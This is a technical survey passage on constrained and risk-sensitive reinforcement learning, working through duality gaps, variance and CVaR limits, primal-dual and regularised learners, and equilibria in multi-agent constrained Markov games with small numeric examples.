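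Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*, apply the same identity to a limit on per-period variance. They update $y$, the multiplier and a neural network policy together, and report a proof that the policies approach a global optimum. But if an agent repeats the gamble at every step under a per-period limit of 16, the algorithm's min-max problem has a value of 5.25, which no permitted policy attains. Such a guarantee needs a condition that rules out these cases.

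### From a limit to a risk weight and back

A designer with a variance limit might want the equivalent risk weight $\beta$, for example to use entropic risk, which has a simple Bellman equation. Prashanth and Fu remark that $\beta$ can be inferred from the limit. When $\beta$ is small, entropic risk is close to $\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R]$. The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda \mathrm{Var}[R]$, so the two match when $\beta \approx 2\lambda$.

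This works when the agent can adjust its risk smoothly. Suppose it can stake a fraction $x$ of its money on the gamble and keep the rest safe, for a return of $5(1-x)$ plus $x$ times the gamble's outcome. The mean is $5 + x$ and the variance is $64x^2$. A variance limit of 16 gives $x = 0.5$. The penalised objective $5 + x - 64\lambda x^2$ has its only maximum at $x = 1/(128\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1/64$ gives the same stake. The matching risk weight is about $1/32 \approx 0.031$, close to the exact entropic weight of 0.029 for that stake. Variance limits and values of $\lambda$ correspond one to one. Tightening the limit to 4, for example, halves the stake and doubles $\lambda$ to 1/32.

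When the agent must randomise between all and nothing, the correspondence no longer holds. Every variance limit strictly between 0 and 64 gives the same multiplier, 1/64, and so the same risk weight. No entropic objective reliably selects $q = 0.247$ either. Because $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$ is linear in $q$, the agent is indifferent between all values of $q$ at $\beta \approx 0.028$ and chooses all or nothing at every other $\beta$.

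A weight inferred from a limit also depends on the environment. If the risky action's prize rises from 10 to 11, its mean rises to 6.8, and the multiplier for a 5% limit on the chance of loss rises from 5 to 9. An agent that keeps the old weight of 5 will always take the risk and lose 20% of the time, while an agent with the limit would still choose $q = 0.25$. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh say $\lambda$ plays a role similar to $\beta$, but they regard the two formulations as suited to different problems, and neither as a replacement for the other.

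Any policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under some limit. Suppose a policy $\pi$ maximises $J - \lambda G$ for some fixed $\lambda$, and set the limit at its own risk, $\kappa = G(\pi)$. A policy with a higher return and no more risk would have a higher penalised score than $\pi$, which is impossible, so $\pi$ has the highest return within the limit. This holds for any risk measure and any environment, but the resulting limits may not be the ones a designer wants. In the randomised gamble, variance penalties produce limits of 0 and 64 but none in between.

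Paternain and colleagues say that, for expected costs, varying the penalty weight gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the limit. They add that the relationship between a particular weight and a particular limit is not simple. The learner also has to find the policy, even when the weight is right.

### Finding the policy as well as the price

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly a correct multiplier can serve a learner. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 solves the problem. With one point for each step at the base and weights $\lambda_1$ and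 $\lambda_2$ for steps at the sites, the learner behaves as follows:

- If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base at every chance and spends half its time there.
- If the larger weight is above 1, it stays at that site for ever.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same.

The gap is zero and the right multipliers are both 1, but knowing them doesn't help the learner choose a policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often requires a random policy. So when the constrained optimum has to be random, several policies must tie for best under the right multiplier.

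A primal-dual learner's policy changes as the multiplier rises and falls. The simplest remedy is averaging, which means storing all the policies and drawing one at random for each run. If a quarter of the stored policies always take the risky action and the rest never do, the mixture has $q = 0.25$, as the 5% limit requires.

Storing the policies takes a lot of memory, and averaging their network parameters is not a substitute, because the resulting network is not the average policy. The limit also holds only on average over the random draw of a policy, so any single stored policy may break it badly. When the limit is on variance, even the mixture as a whole can break it. The same mixture has an average variance of 16 across its policies, but the variance of its return is 16.19. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, an even mixture of the two actions has an average variance of 0.5 and an actual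 variance of 0.75.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier part of the state the policy sees. The agent trains on randomly drawn values of $\lambda$ to learn a good policy for every value. After training, it keeps updating $\lambda$ from the costs it incurs and uses the current value to choose its actions.

Suppose the agent faces the gamble repeatedly and may lose in at most 5% of rounds. With a step size of 1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.95 after each loss and falls by 0.05 after every other round, so it tracks how far the agent's losses have exceeded the limit. The agent takes the risk while $\lambda$ is below 5 and plays safe while it is above 5. In the long run, about a quarter of its rounds are risky.

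If Slater's condition holds, costs are bounded and their estimates are unbiased, the long-run average cost stays within the limit with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier and $B$ bounds the difference between the cost and its limit in any round. In the repeated gamble, a step size of 0.1 gives a shortfall of at most 0.045. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested a larger version of the site problem, in which the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs.

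An ordinary primal-dual learner has a similar property if it keeps learning, but it reacts slowly. In the test with two sites, the agent that observed its multiplier changed its behaviour as soon as the multiplier passed 1, whereas the ordinary learner took about 8,000 runs longer because it had to relearn the policy each time.

Both guarantees concern averages over time. An agent that faces the gamble only once starts with $\lambda = 0$ and takes the risk.

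**Regularisation.** A third remedy changes the objective so that training ends in a single usable policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, which gives every multiplier exactly one best policy. In the gamble with a limit on losses, that policy is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 - 0.2\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a multiplier of 5.55 gives $q = 0.25$, and the agent is no longer indifferent. In general, the agent loses some reward because the bonus encourages it to randomise even where it shouldn't.

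To speed up convergence, Lu and colleagues also add $\frac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to the function that the multiplier minimises. This term pulls the multiplier towards zero, so the final policy exceeds the limit by about $\mu\lambda$. With $\mu = 0.001$, the chance of loss in the gamble settles at about 0.055 instead of 0.05.

The method makes $K$ policy updates for each multiplier update. If the first policy is already accurate for the starting multiplier, the number of policy updates needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{2 + 3/2^K}$. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about 3,200 times as many updates with $K = 1$ and about 240 times as many with $K = 3$. In a test on a choice between two actions much like the gamble, where the best policy takes one action 30% of the time, the method settled on the right probabilities, while an older primal-dual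 method kept oscillating.

The theorems of Lu and colleagues cover only limits on expected values. An entropy bonus can still help with a variance limit if it outweighs the convexity that variance introduces. In the gamble, $\tau = 0.01$ is enough to make the penalised objective concave, and the right multiplier then leads to $q = 0.247$. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, $\tau$ would have to exceed about 0.51, which is a large bonus when the better action earns only 1.

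### Risk in both the objective and the constraint

A designer can combine the two forms. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) put a risk measure in the objective and others in the constraints. The measures all belong to the family that includes CVaR and entropic risk, and each has its own set-aside amount $\xi$.

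For fixed amounts, both the objective and the constraints are ordinary expectations, so the zero-gap theorem applies. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the amounts outside the problem of finding the multipliers:

$$\max_\xi\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; L(\pi, \xi, \lambda) .$$

The order of optimization matters in the gamble with a CVaR floor of 3. If the agent chooses $\xi$ and $q$ together for each value of the multiplier, the result is the dual value, 5.667. If $\xi$ is first fixed at 5, the floor becomes $5 - 6q \ge 3$, which is linear in $q$. The multiplier is then 1/6 and the value is 5.333, the true optimum. But if the search for $\xi$ starts at 10, no policy can meet the floor. Lee and colleagues rule this out by assuming a range of $\xi$ values, including the best one, for which some policy strictly satisfies every limit. In the gamble, any range that includes 5 and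 stays strictly between 3 and 7 works.

Their measures apply to the reward at each step, weighted by the discounted time the agent spends in each state, not to the total return. The two are the same in the one-step gamble, but over longer runs a per-step measure has the same weakness as the single-period CVaR described earlier. Lee and colleagues say that no meaningful relation between the Lagrangian and the original problem could be shown for earlier methods that used CVaR of the total return in both the objective and the constraint. Fixing $\xi$ should help with those methods too if the state includes the reward collected so far, but the agent would then have to learn over the larger state space that makes total-return CVaR slow to optimise.

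## Why the connection can fail when several agents choose independently

A single agent with a limit on expected cost can mix any two of its policies in any proportion, which closes the duality gap. Agents that randomise independently cannot mix their joint behaviour as freely. If two agents each choose action 2 half the time, independently of each other, exactly one of them will choose it in half of all cases. When such mismatches are heavily penalised, the best value under the limit can fall short of the dual value, even if the agents share the same objective.

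### A two-agent game with a gap

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove this with a very small example. Two agents choose once between actions 1 and 2, and both receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 4 |

The team also incurs a cost of 1 if both agents choose action 2, and its expected cost must be at most 1/2. The expected cost equals the probability that both choose action 2, so the limit is a chance constraint.

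Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose action 2. If they randomise independently,

$$J(p,q) = 3 - p - q + 3pq, \qquad G(p,q) = pq \le \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

For a given value of $pq$, the reward is highest when $p + q$ is smallest, which means $p = q$. Along that line the reward is $3 - 2p + 3p^2$, which falls until $p = 1/3$ and then rises. The best permitted choice is therefore at one end of the range. At $p = 0$ the team earns 3, and at $p = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707$ it earns $4.5 - \sqrt{2} \approx 3.09$. (The paper once prints this optimum as 3.)

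The Lagrangian is

$$L(p,q,\lambda) = 3 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} - p - q + (3 - \lambda)\,pq .$$

The Lagrangian is bilinear (linear in each of $p$ and $q$ when the other is fixed), so it always reaches its maximum at a corner, where neither agent randomises. It equals $3 + \lambda/2$ if both agents choose action 1 and $4 - \lambda/2$ if both choose action 2. A mismatch gives $2 + \lambda/2$, which is always less than $3 + \lambda/2$. The larger of the first two values is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both are 3.5, so the dual value is 3.5 and the duality gap is about 0.41.

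No multiplier makes the best independent policies optimal for the team. Their cost equals the limit, so the penalty term is zero and $L$ is 3.09 at every $\lambda$, while the maximum of $L$ is never below 3.5. This is worse than the single-agent gamble with a chance constraint, where the best permitted policy tied for the maximum at the right multiplier. Here, two other policies tie at $\lambda = 1$, and a designer who solves the dual problem may get either "both choose 1", which earns 3, or "both choose 2", which has twice the permitted cost.

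A primal-dual learner that finds the best joint policy at each multiplier alternates between these two. If each agent instead improves only its own policy and both start on action 2, neither switches by itself until $\lambda$ exceeds 2, because switching earns 2 and staying earns $4 - \lambda$. Both then move to action 1. The multiplier falls back to zero, but neither agent returns to action 2, because switching back alone earns 2 instead of 3. The team ends within its limit with a reward of 3.

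With a shared limit $\kappa$ below 4/9, the best independent policy is always to choose action 1, for a reward of 3, while the dual value is $3 + \kappa$, so the gap is $\kappa$. The gap is largest at $\kappa = 4/9$, where it is 0.44. It then shrinks to 0.23 at $\kappa = 0.75$ and to zero at $\kappa = 1$, where the limit no longer excludes any policy.

The gap can also appear when each agent has its own limit instead of a shared one. Suppose each agent may choose action 2 at most half the time. The best independent policies then earn 3, while the dual value is again 3.5, with a multiplier of 1/2 for each agent. The gap arises because the agents randomise separately and the reward depends on their actions matching.

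Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had applied Lagrangian methods to cooperating agents with good experimental results. The counterexample shows that the single-agent theorem does not justify using these methods with several agents, not that the methods usually fail.

### A shared coin closes the gap

If the two agents see the same fair coin flip before they act, they can both choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. Their expected reward is then $(3+4)/2 = 3.5$ and their expected cost is 1/2, so the team reaches the dual value within the limit. Neither agent has a reason to deviate from this rule, because the other will follow it and a mismatch earns only 2.

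With this shared randomness, the team can use any probability distribution over the four joint actions. It therefore acts as a single agent with four actions, and the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies. Without the coin, the team can use only distributions that factor into one policy per agent, and the coin's distribution does not factor this way. Two independent policies that never produce a mismatch must both be deterministic.

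The averaging remedy for a single agent, which stores the policies from training and draws one at random for each run, can fail for a team whose agents draw independently. Suppose half of a team's stored policies are "both choose 1" and half are "both choose 2". If the team makes one draw for everyone, it earns 3.5 on average. If each agent draws from its own store, then $p = q = 1/2$ and the team earns 2.75 on average, less than it would by always choosing action 1.

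Agents can sometimes use the time step in place of the coin. If they play the game twice, with a limit of 1 on the total expected cost, they can both choose action 1 the first time and action 2 the second time. They earn 7, an average of 3.5 per round, without randomising. So the gap in a long problem may be smaller than the one-step example suggests, if policies can depend on time.

The difference between independent and common randomness matters for a theorem about teams whose members each see only part of the state. In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) state that such teams have no duality gap when each agent randomises independently, with "no common randomness". (A POMDP is a decision problem in which an agent does not fully observe the state.) They repeat the claim in a companion preprint, *Cooperative Multi-Agent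 Constrained POMDPs* (2023), and base a primal-dual learning method on it.

The claim conflicts with the counterexample. If the game moves after the first choice to a final state with no rewards or costs, it satisfies the assumptions of both preprints and still has a gap. The proof in the first preprint applies a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies. But averaging two joint policies under which the agents choose independently generally produces one under which their choices are correlated, so the set of independent policies is not convex.

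The version published in December 2023, *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, changes the setup by letting the team jointly draw one complete set of policies from a probability distribution before the first step. Each agent then follows its own policy and randomises independently. With this joint draw, the theorem holds for discounted costs over an infinite horizon if there are finitely many actions, countably many possible observations and bounded constraint costs. The cost in the objective needs only a lower bound. If some mixture of policies keeps every constraint cost strictly below its limit, there are also multipliers at which the best mixture is optimal.

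The agents need no further signal during the run, so robots could load the same random number before they separate. But the limit holds only on average over the draw. If the team tosses its coin once and then plays 100 rounds, there is a 50% chance that it will incur the cost in all 100.

### Limits that depend on what others do

Agents with different interests may have no reason to follow a common plan. The standard model for them is the constrained Markov game, a Markov game in which expected costs must stay within limits. Agent $i$'s permitted policies are

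$$\Pi^i(\pi^{-i}) = \big\{ \pi^i : G^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) \le \kappa^i \big\} .$$

A limit is private if it binds only agent $i$, and shared if the same cost and the same limit bind everyone. Whether an agent meets a private limit may still depend on others' behaviour. For example, staying within a fuel budget might depend only on the driver's route, but staying under a cap on the driver's own chance of a collision also depends on how others drive.

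A generalised Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi_*$ that meets every limit and satisfies

$$J^i(\pi^i_*, \pi^{-i}_*) \ge J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*) \quad \text{for every } \pi^i \in \Pi^i(\pi^{-i}_*) .$$

A generalised Nash equilibrium differs from an ordinary one only in that each agent compares its policy with permitted alternatives. This can make many outcomes stable. In the two-agent game, every pair with $pq = 1/2$ and both probabilities at least 1/2 is a generalised Nash equilibrium, with a reward between 3 and 3.09. At $p = 1$ and $q = 1/2$, for instance, agent 2 would like to choose action 2 more often, but the constraint forbids this given agent 1's policy. The team would earn more if agent 1 chose action 2 less often and agent 2 chose it more often, but agent 1 loses if it changes its policy alone.

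Other games have no equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 from action 2 and nothing from action 1, but must keep the probability that both agents choose action 2 at zero. Agent 2 has no constraint. It earns 1 if both agents choose action 2, loses 1 if only it does, and earns nothing from action 1.

- If agent 2 ever chooses action 2, agent 1 must always choose action 1. Agent 2 then does better by never choosing action 2.
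- If agent 2 never chooses action 2, agent 1 always does. Agent 2 then wants to join it.

Raising agent 1's limit from 0 to 0.1 restores an equilibrium, in which agent 1 chooses action 2 half the time and agent 2 chooses it 20% of the time. Applying the zero limit to both agents also restores an equilibrium. Agent 1 then always chooses action 2, and agent 2 cannot choose it too without breaking the limit they now share.

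Both repairs correspond to general results. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) credits Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz with defining constrained Markov games in 2000 and giving sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time. A common sufficient condition is a strong version of Slater's condition. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (Patris, Stavroulakis and colleagues, 2024) formulates it as a requirement that each agent can meet its own limits with room to spare by changing only its own policy, whatever the others do. Agent 1 can do this by choosing action 1 if its limit is 0.1, but cannot do it if its limit is zero.

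The condition is hard to meet for a risk limit in a competitive game, because each agent must be able to keep its risk within the limit whatever its rivals do. It would fail in the earlier example, where a rival's coin flip gave agent $i$ a variance of 100 regardless of what agent $i$ did.

*On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) studies agents that may receive correlated recommendations, such as from a shared coin flip. In a constrained correlated equilibrium, any change an agent could make alone is either unprofitable or forbidden. The paper shows that a strong Slater-type condition is necessary for such an equilibrium to exist when each agent has its own limit that depends on the other agents, but a much weaker one is enough when all agents share the same limits.

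For agents that randomise independently, *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) extends two classical theorems. Debreu's 1952 theorem allows different limits for different agents but assumes that every agent always has a permitted response. Rosen's 1965 theorem drops that assumption for shared limits but requires the set of permitted joint policies to be convex. Even the simple limit $pq \le 1/2$ violates this requirement, because the pairs $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ satisfy the limit but their midpoint, $(0.75, 0.75)$, gives $pq = 0.5625$.

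Jordan and Kamgarpour instead require that each agent's permitted set be convex when the others' policies are fixed, and that every agent at the edge of the limits be able to move back inside by changing only its own policy. They prove that each connected piece of the permitted region can then be shrunk continuously to a point within that piece. A fixed-point theorem for such regions gives an equilibrium when the agents respond one after another. If they all responded at once, their combined choices could break the limit. Their result covers one-step games with continuous strategies and concave rewards, and it applies to the two-agent game.

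### One multiplier or several

With the others' policies fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem. If its limit is on an expected cost and it can meet the limit with room to spare, there is a multiplier $\lambda^i$ at which its equilibrium policy maximises

$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*) - \lambda^i G^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*) .$$

Under these conditions, every generalised Nash equilibrium is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent has a penalised objective. To that extent, Ghaemi and colleagues' remark that multipliers turn implicit risk into explicit risk still holds for several agents.

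The reverse does not hold, because the penalised game may have other equilibria that break the limit. In the two-agent game, the best independent policies correspond to a multiplier of $3 - \sqrt{2} \approx 1.59$ for both agents. With this multiplier, neither agent gains by changing its policy alone, but "both choose 2" is also an equilibrium and has twice the permitted cost. The best pair is also unstable. If both agents raise their probability of action 2 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the Lagrangian rises by $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon^2$, and the same happens if both lower it. Learners that follow their own gradients with the multiplier fixed at this value will therefore generally drift away from the best pair.

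Each private limit needs its own multiplier, since one agent may be at its limit while another is well inside. With a shared limit, the agents may have the same multiplier or different ones, depending on the equilibrium. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Locally-Aware Constrained Games on Networks*, give an example that, in terms of rewards, reads

$$J^1 = u_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_1^2, \qquad J^2 = 2u_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_2^2, \qquad u_1 + u_2 \le 1 ,$$

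where agent $i$ chooses the number $u_i$. Without the limit, the agents would choose 1 and 2. With it, setting each agent's penalised derivative to zero gives $\lambda^1 = 1 - u_1$ and $\lambda^2 = 2 - u_2$. Any pair that adds up to 1 and keeps both multipliers at zero or above is an equilibrium.

| Equilibrium $(u_1, u_2)$ | $\lambda^1$ | $\lambda^2$ | Reward of agent 1 | Reward of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
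| $(-1, 2)$ | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 2 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The middle row is the variational equilibrium, in which the shared limit has the same Lagrange multiplier for every agent. The first row is the result if only agent 1 accounts for the limit. Agent 2 then chooses as if there were no limit, and agent 1 makes the whole adjustment needed to meet it. Peng and colleagues describe variational equilibria as a refinement, because the broader equilibrium concept can allow too many outcomes to give a useful prediction.

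A designer can compute one multiplier from the shared cost and send it to every agent, so that all agents weigh that cost equally. If the agents keep separate multipliers, the outcome may depend on details of training. Suppose two agents' multipliers start at zero, both agents adjust their choices quickly, and agent 1 updates its multiplier with a step size three times as large as agent 2's. The multipliers settle at 1.5 and 0.5, and the agents choose −0.5 and 1.5. Agent 1 ends up with less of the shared allowance only because its step size was larger.

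The two-agent game works similarly. At $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.625$, for example, the agents' multipliers are 1.4 and 1.75. Of the equilibria where both agents randomise and the limit binds, only the best has equal multipliers.

### Finding an equilibrium without the joint dual problem

Most algorithms with guarantees are for potential games. In these there is one function $\Phi$, the potential, whose change always equals the change in an agent's own return when that agent alone changes its policy:

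$$J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - J^i(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) = \Phi(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) - \Phi(\tilde\pi^i, \pi^{-i}) .$$

For a team with a shared reward, the potential $\Phi$ is the expected return. Some games with conflicting interests, such as traffic congestion, also have a potential.

Alatur and colleagues prove that policies that maximise the potential within a shared limit form a generalised Nash equilibrium. They also show that penalising every agent by the same $\lambda$ per unit of shared cost gives a potential game with no limit. Good algorithms exist for such games, but this Lagrangian approach can fail because there may be a duality gap between the constrained and penalised problems.

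**Coordinate ascent.** Their alternative lets one agent change its policy at a time:

1. The agents start from policies that meet the limit.
2. Each agent computes its best permitted policy, to within $\varepsilon/2$, while the others keep theirs fixed.
3. The agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy.
4. The process repeats until no agent's computed gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$.

The second step is a single-agent problem with no duality gap, so an agent can safely use a multiplier there. Each adopted change raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$ in total. The process therefore stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, and no agent can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

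The policies must stay within the limit throughout. If one agent adopts a policy that slightly exceeds it, the others may have no permitted response, and the process can get stuck. With one limit, finding a permitted starting point is easy, because the agents can jointly minimise the cost and some deterministic policy achieves the minimum. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a proof that with several limits the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the limits are shared and each agent's permitted set is convex.

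When the agents must learn how the environment works, the number of samples they need grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ if they can query a simulator for any state and action. If they can only act in the environment and must stay within the limit while exploring, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$. The bounds also grow with the length of a run, $H$, as $H^8$ and $H^{10}$ respectively.

In one experiment, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid in six steps and had to keep their expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. Coordinate ascent found policies under which they collided with probability 0.1, but under one solution of the dual problem they collided every time.

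The method finds an equilibrium, which need not be the best one. In the two-agent game, agents that start at $p = q = 1/2$ earn a reward of 2.75. Either agent can gain 0.25 by always choosing action 2, which uses up the whole limit. Whichever agent goes first makes this change, and the process stops with a reward of 3.

**The independent proximal method.** Jordan and colleagues remove the need to take turns. Each agent sees the common state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost. In effect, the agents solve a sequence of easier problems, here written for rewards:

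$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \Phi(\pi) - \frac{\|\pi - \pi_t\|^2}{2\eta} \;:\; G(\pi) + \frac{\|\pi - \pi_t\|^2}{2\eta} + \beta \le \kappa \Big\} .$$

The squared distance penalizes large changes, and with a small enough $\eta$ it makes both the objective and the limit well behaved. The margin $\beta$ keeps the exact solution strictly inside the limit. The agents do not know $\Phi$, but each can follow the gradient of its own return, which equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to its own policy. Every agent takes a step to raise its return when the estimated cost is acceptable, and a step to lower the shared cost otherwise.

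With exact gradients, the method reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. With sampled runs, it needs about $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples, and the guarantee holds in expectation for one of the policies produced during training. Under this upper bound, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller could take up to ten million times as many samples. For comparison, the best bound Jordan and colleagues cite for independent learning without constraints is $1/\varepsilon^{4.5}$.

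Starting from $p = q = 1/2$ in the two-agent game, the exact version of this method does better than coordinate ascent. The game is symmetric, so the agents raise their probabilities together and approach 0.707 each, for a reward near 3.09. Starting from $p = q = 0.2$, however, both agents lower their probabilities and converge to action 1.

Jordan and colleagues tested the method on a pollution game with two, four and eight factories. Each factory earned more from dirty production but paid a tax when the environment was polluted, and a shared limit on clean production kept total output from falling too low. The policies converged and approximately satisfied the limit.

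The agents are independent only in a qualified sense, because they must all run the same algorithm from a permitted starting point. The analysis also assumes that they all pick the same randomly chosen step of the inner loop as their next policy, which requires a small amount of shared randomness. The guarantee covers a single shared cost. If agents have different limits on that cost, they can all adopt the strictest one, but handling different cost functions remains an open problem for the method.

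For one-step games, Jordan and Kamgarpour add a logarithmic barrier to the objective, a term that falls without bound as the agents approach the limit. Each agent follows the gradient of its own reward plus the barrier and adapts its step size to the distance from the limit. In potential games with exact gradients, this takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ iterations, and the agents never leave the permitted region.

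Patris and colleagues study private limits that depend only on an agent's own strategy. Each agent has its own multipliers, and no agent's problem has a duality gap while the others' strategies stay fixed. Their method adds a term that keeps the multipliers from growing too large. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations and may exceed the limits by up to $\varepsilon$. In the two-agent game with private limits, $p = q = 1/2$ is an equilibrium, so a method of this kind could stop there, where the team earns 2.75, although it could earn 3.

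| Method | Games covered | Limits | How agents update | Iterations | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent (Alatur and colleagues) | Markov potential games | Shared | One at a time | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ or $1/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Proximal method (Jordan and colleagues) | Markov potential games | One shared cost | Simultaneously | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^7$ |
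| Log barrier (Jordan and Kamgarpour) | One-step potential games | Shared | Simultaneously | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | Exact gradients |
| Separate multipliers (Patris and colleagues) | One-step potential games | Private, own strategy only | Simultaneously | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Exact gradients |

The iteration counts are not directly comparable, because one round of coordinate ascent includes a complete single-agent problem for every agent.

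Some work relaxes the requirement of an exact potential. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Das and Eksin for games with shared constraints in which the potential may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Etesami's own algorithm needs no potential. It assumes that each agent's state depends only on that agent's past states and actions, so agents affect one another only through rewards. Etesami's games have no shared constraints, but under the same assumption a shared long-run average cost would be linear in each agent's occupancy measure when the others' are fixed. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists for this kind of structure.

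Outside potential games, a correlated equilibrium is an easier target than a Nash equilibrium. Jordan and colleagues note that Chen and co-authors gave a primal-dual algorithm for constrained Markov games of this kind in 2022. Correlation allows joint randomisation, which also closes the gap in the team example.

### Limits on variance and CVaR

The results for Markov games above concern limits on expected costs. These limits include chance constraints, but a chance constraint on an agent's total return again requires the state to record the rewards collected so far. When several agents have such constraints on their own returns, the state needs a running total for each of them, and methods that assume a common state require every agent to see all the totals.

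A limit on variance can make an agent's set of permitted policies non-convex. Suppose that, given the others' policies, agent $i$ chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 10. If it chooses the 10 with probability $p$, the variance of its payoff is $100p(1-p)$. A variance limit of 9 permits $p \le 0.1$ and $p \ge 0.9$ but nothing in between, so the existence theorems of Debreu, Rosen, and Jordan and Kamgarpour, which require a convex set, do not apply.

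A variance limit can remove a game's equilibrium. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Without a limit, the equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly, which gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Every outcome is 1 or −1, so the variance is $1 - m^2$, where $m$ is agent 1's mean return. Under a shared variance limit of 0.5, $m$ must therefore be at least 0.71 or at most −0.71. If $m$ is positive, agent 2 can reverse the sign of $m$ by swapping its probabilities of heads and tails, which leaves the variance unchanged. If $m$ is negative, agent 1 can do the same. One agent can always gain from a permitted change, so there is no equilibrium.

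A floor on CVaR can split the permitted set in the same way. In the earlier choice between a safe 5 and a risky 10 or −10, with a floor of 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent may take the risky action with probability at most 0.583 or at least 0.75.

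## Equilibria between agents whose objectives include risk

An agent whose objective includes risk has no risk constraint, so the other agents' choices don't restrict which policies it can use. The ordinary Nash equilibrium therefore applies instead of the generalised one, with a risk measure $G^i$ in place of the expected return $J^i$. But a game may still have no equilibrium, because some risk measures make agents unwilling to randomise.

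### Why agents must be willing to randomise

In matching pennies a predictable agent loses, so the only equilibrium has both agents randomising. John Nash proved that every one-shot game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium if each agent's best responses to the others' policies always form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Expected return meets this condition because it is linear in the agent's own action probabilities.

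Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, points out that the argument doesn't need linearity, only that a mixture of two policies never scores below the worse of the two. Many explicit risk measures violate even this weaker condition. Mean minus weighted variance can violate it because switching between actions with different means adds variance, as in the earlier gamble. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ also violates it in that gamble, where it is 5 for the safe action, 2 for the risky one, and 1.25 for an agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.625.

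Crawford's example of a game without an equilibrium has two agents with two actions each. The table shows what agent 2 pays agent 1, where $a$ and $b$ are positive.

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | $a$ | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 0 | $b$ |

Set $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and let agent 1 maximise its mean payoff minus half the variance. If agent 2 chooses action 1 with probability $q$, then agent 1's two actions are worth

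$$2q - 2q(1-q) = 2q^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-q) - \tfrac{1}{2}q(1-q) .$$

Agent 1's two actions are each worth 0.418 at $q \approx 0.457$, but an even mixture of them is worth only 0.401. At every other $q$, one action is better than both the other action and any mixture. Agent 1 therefore never randomises. But if agent 1 always chooses action 1, agent 2 chooses action 2 and loses nothing. Agent 1 then prefers action 2, agent 2 switches to action 1, and the cycle repeats. One agent of this kind is enough to remove the equilibrium, even if the other is risk-neutral.

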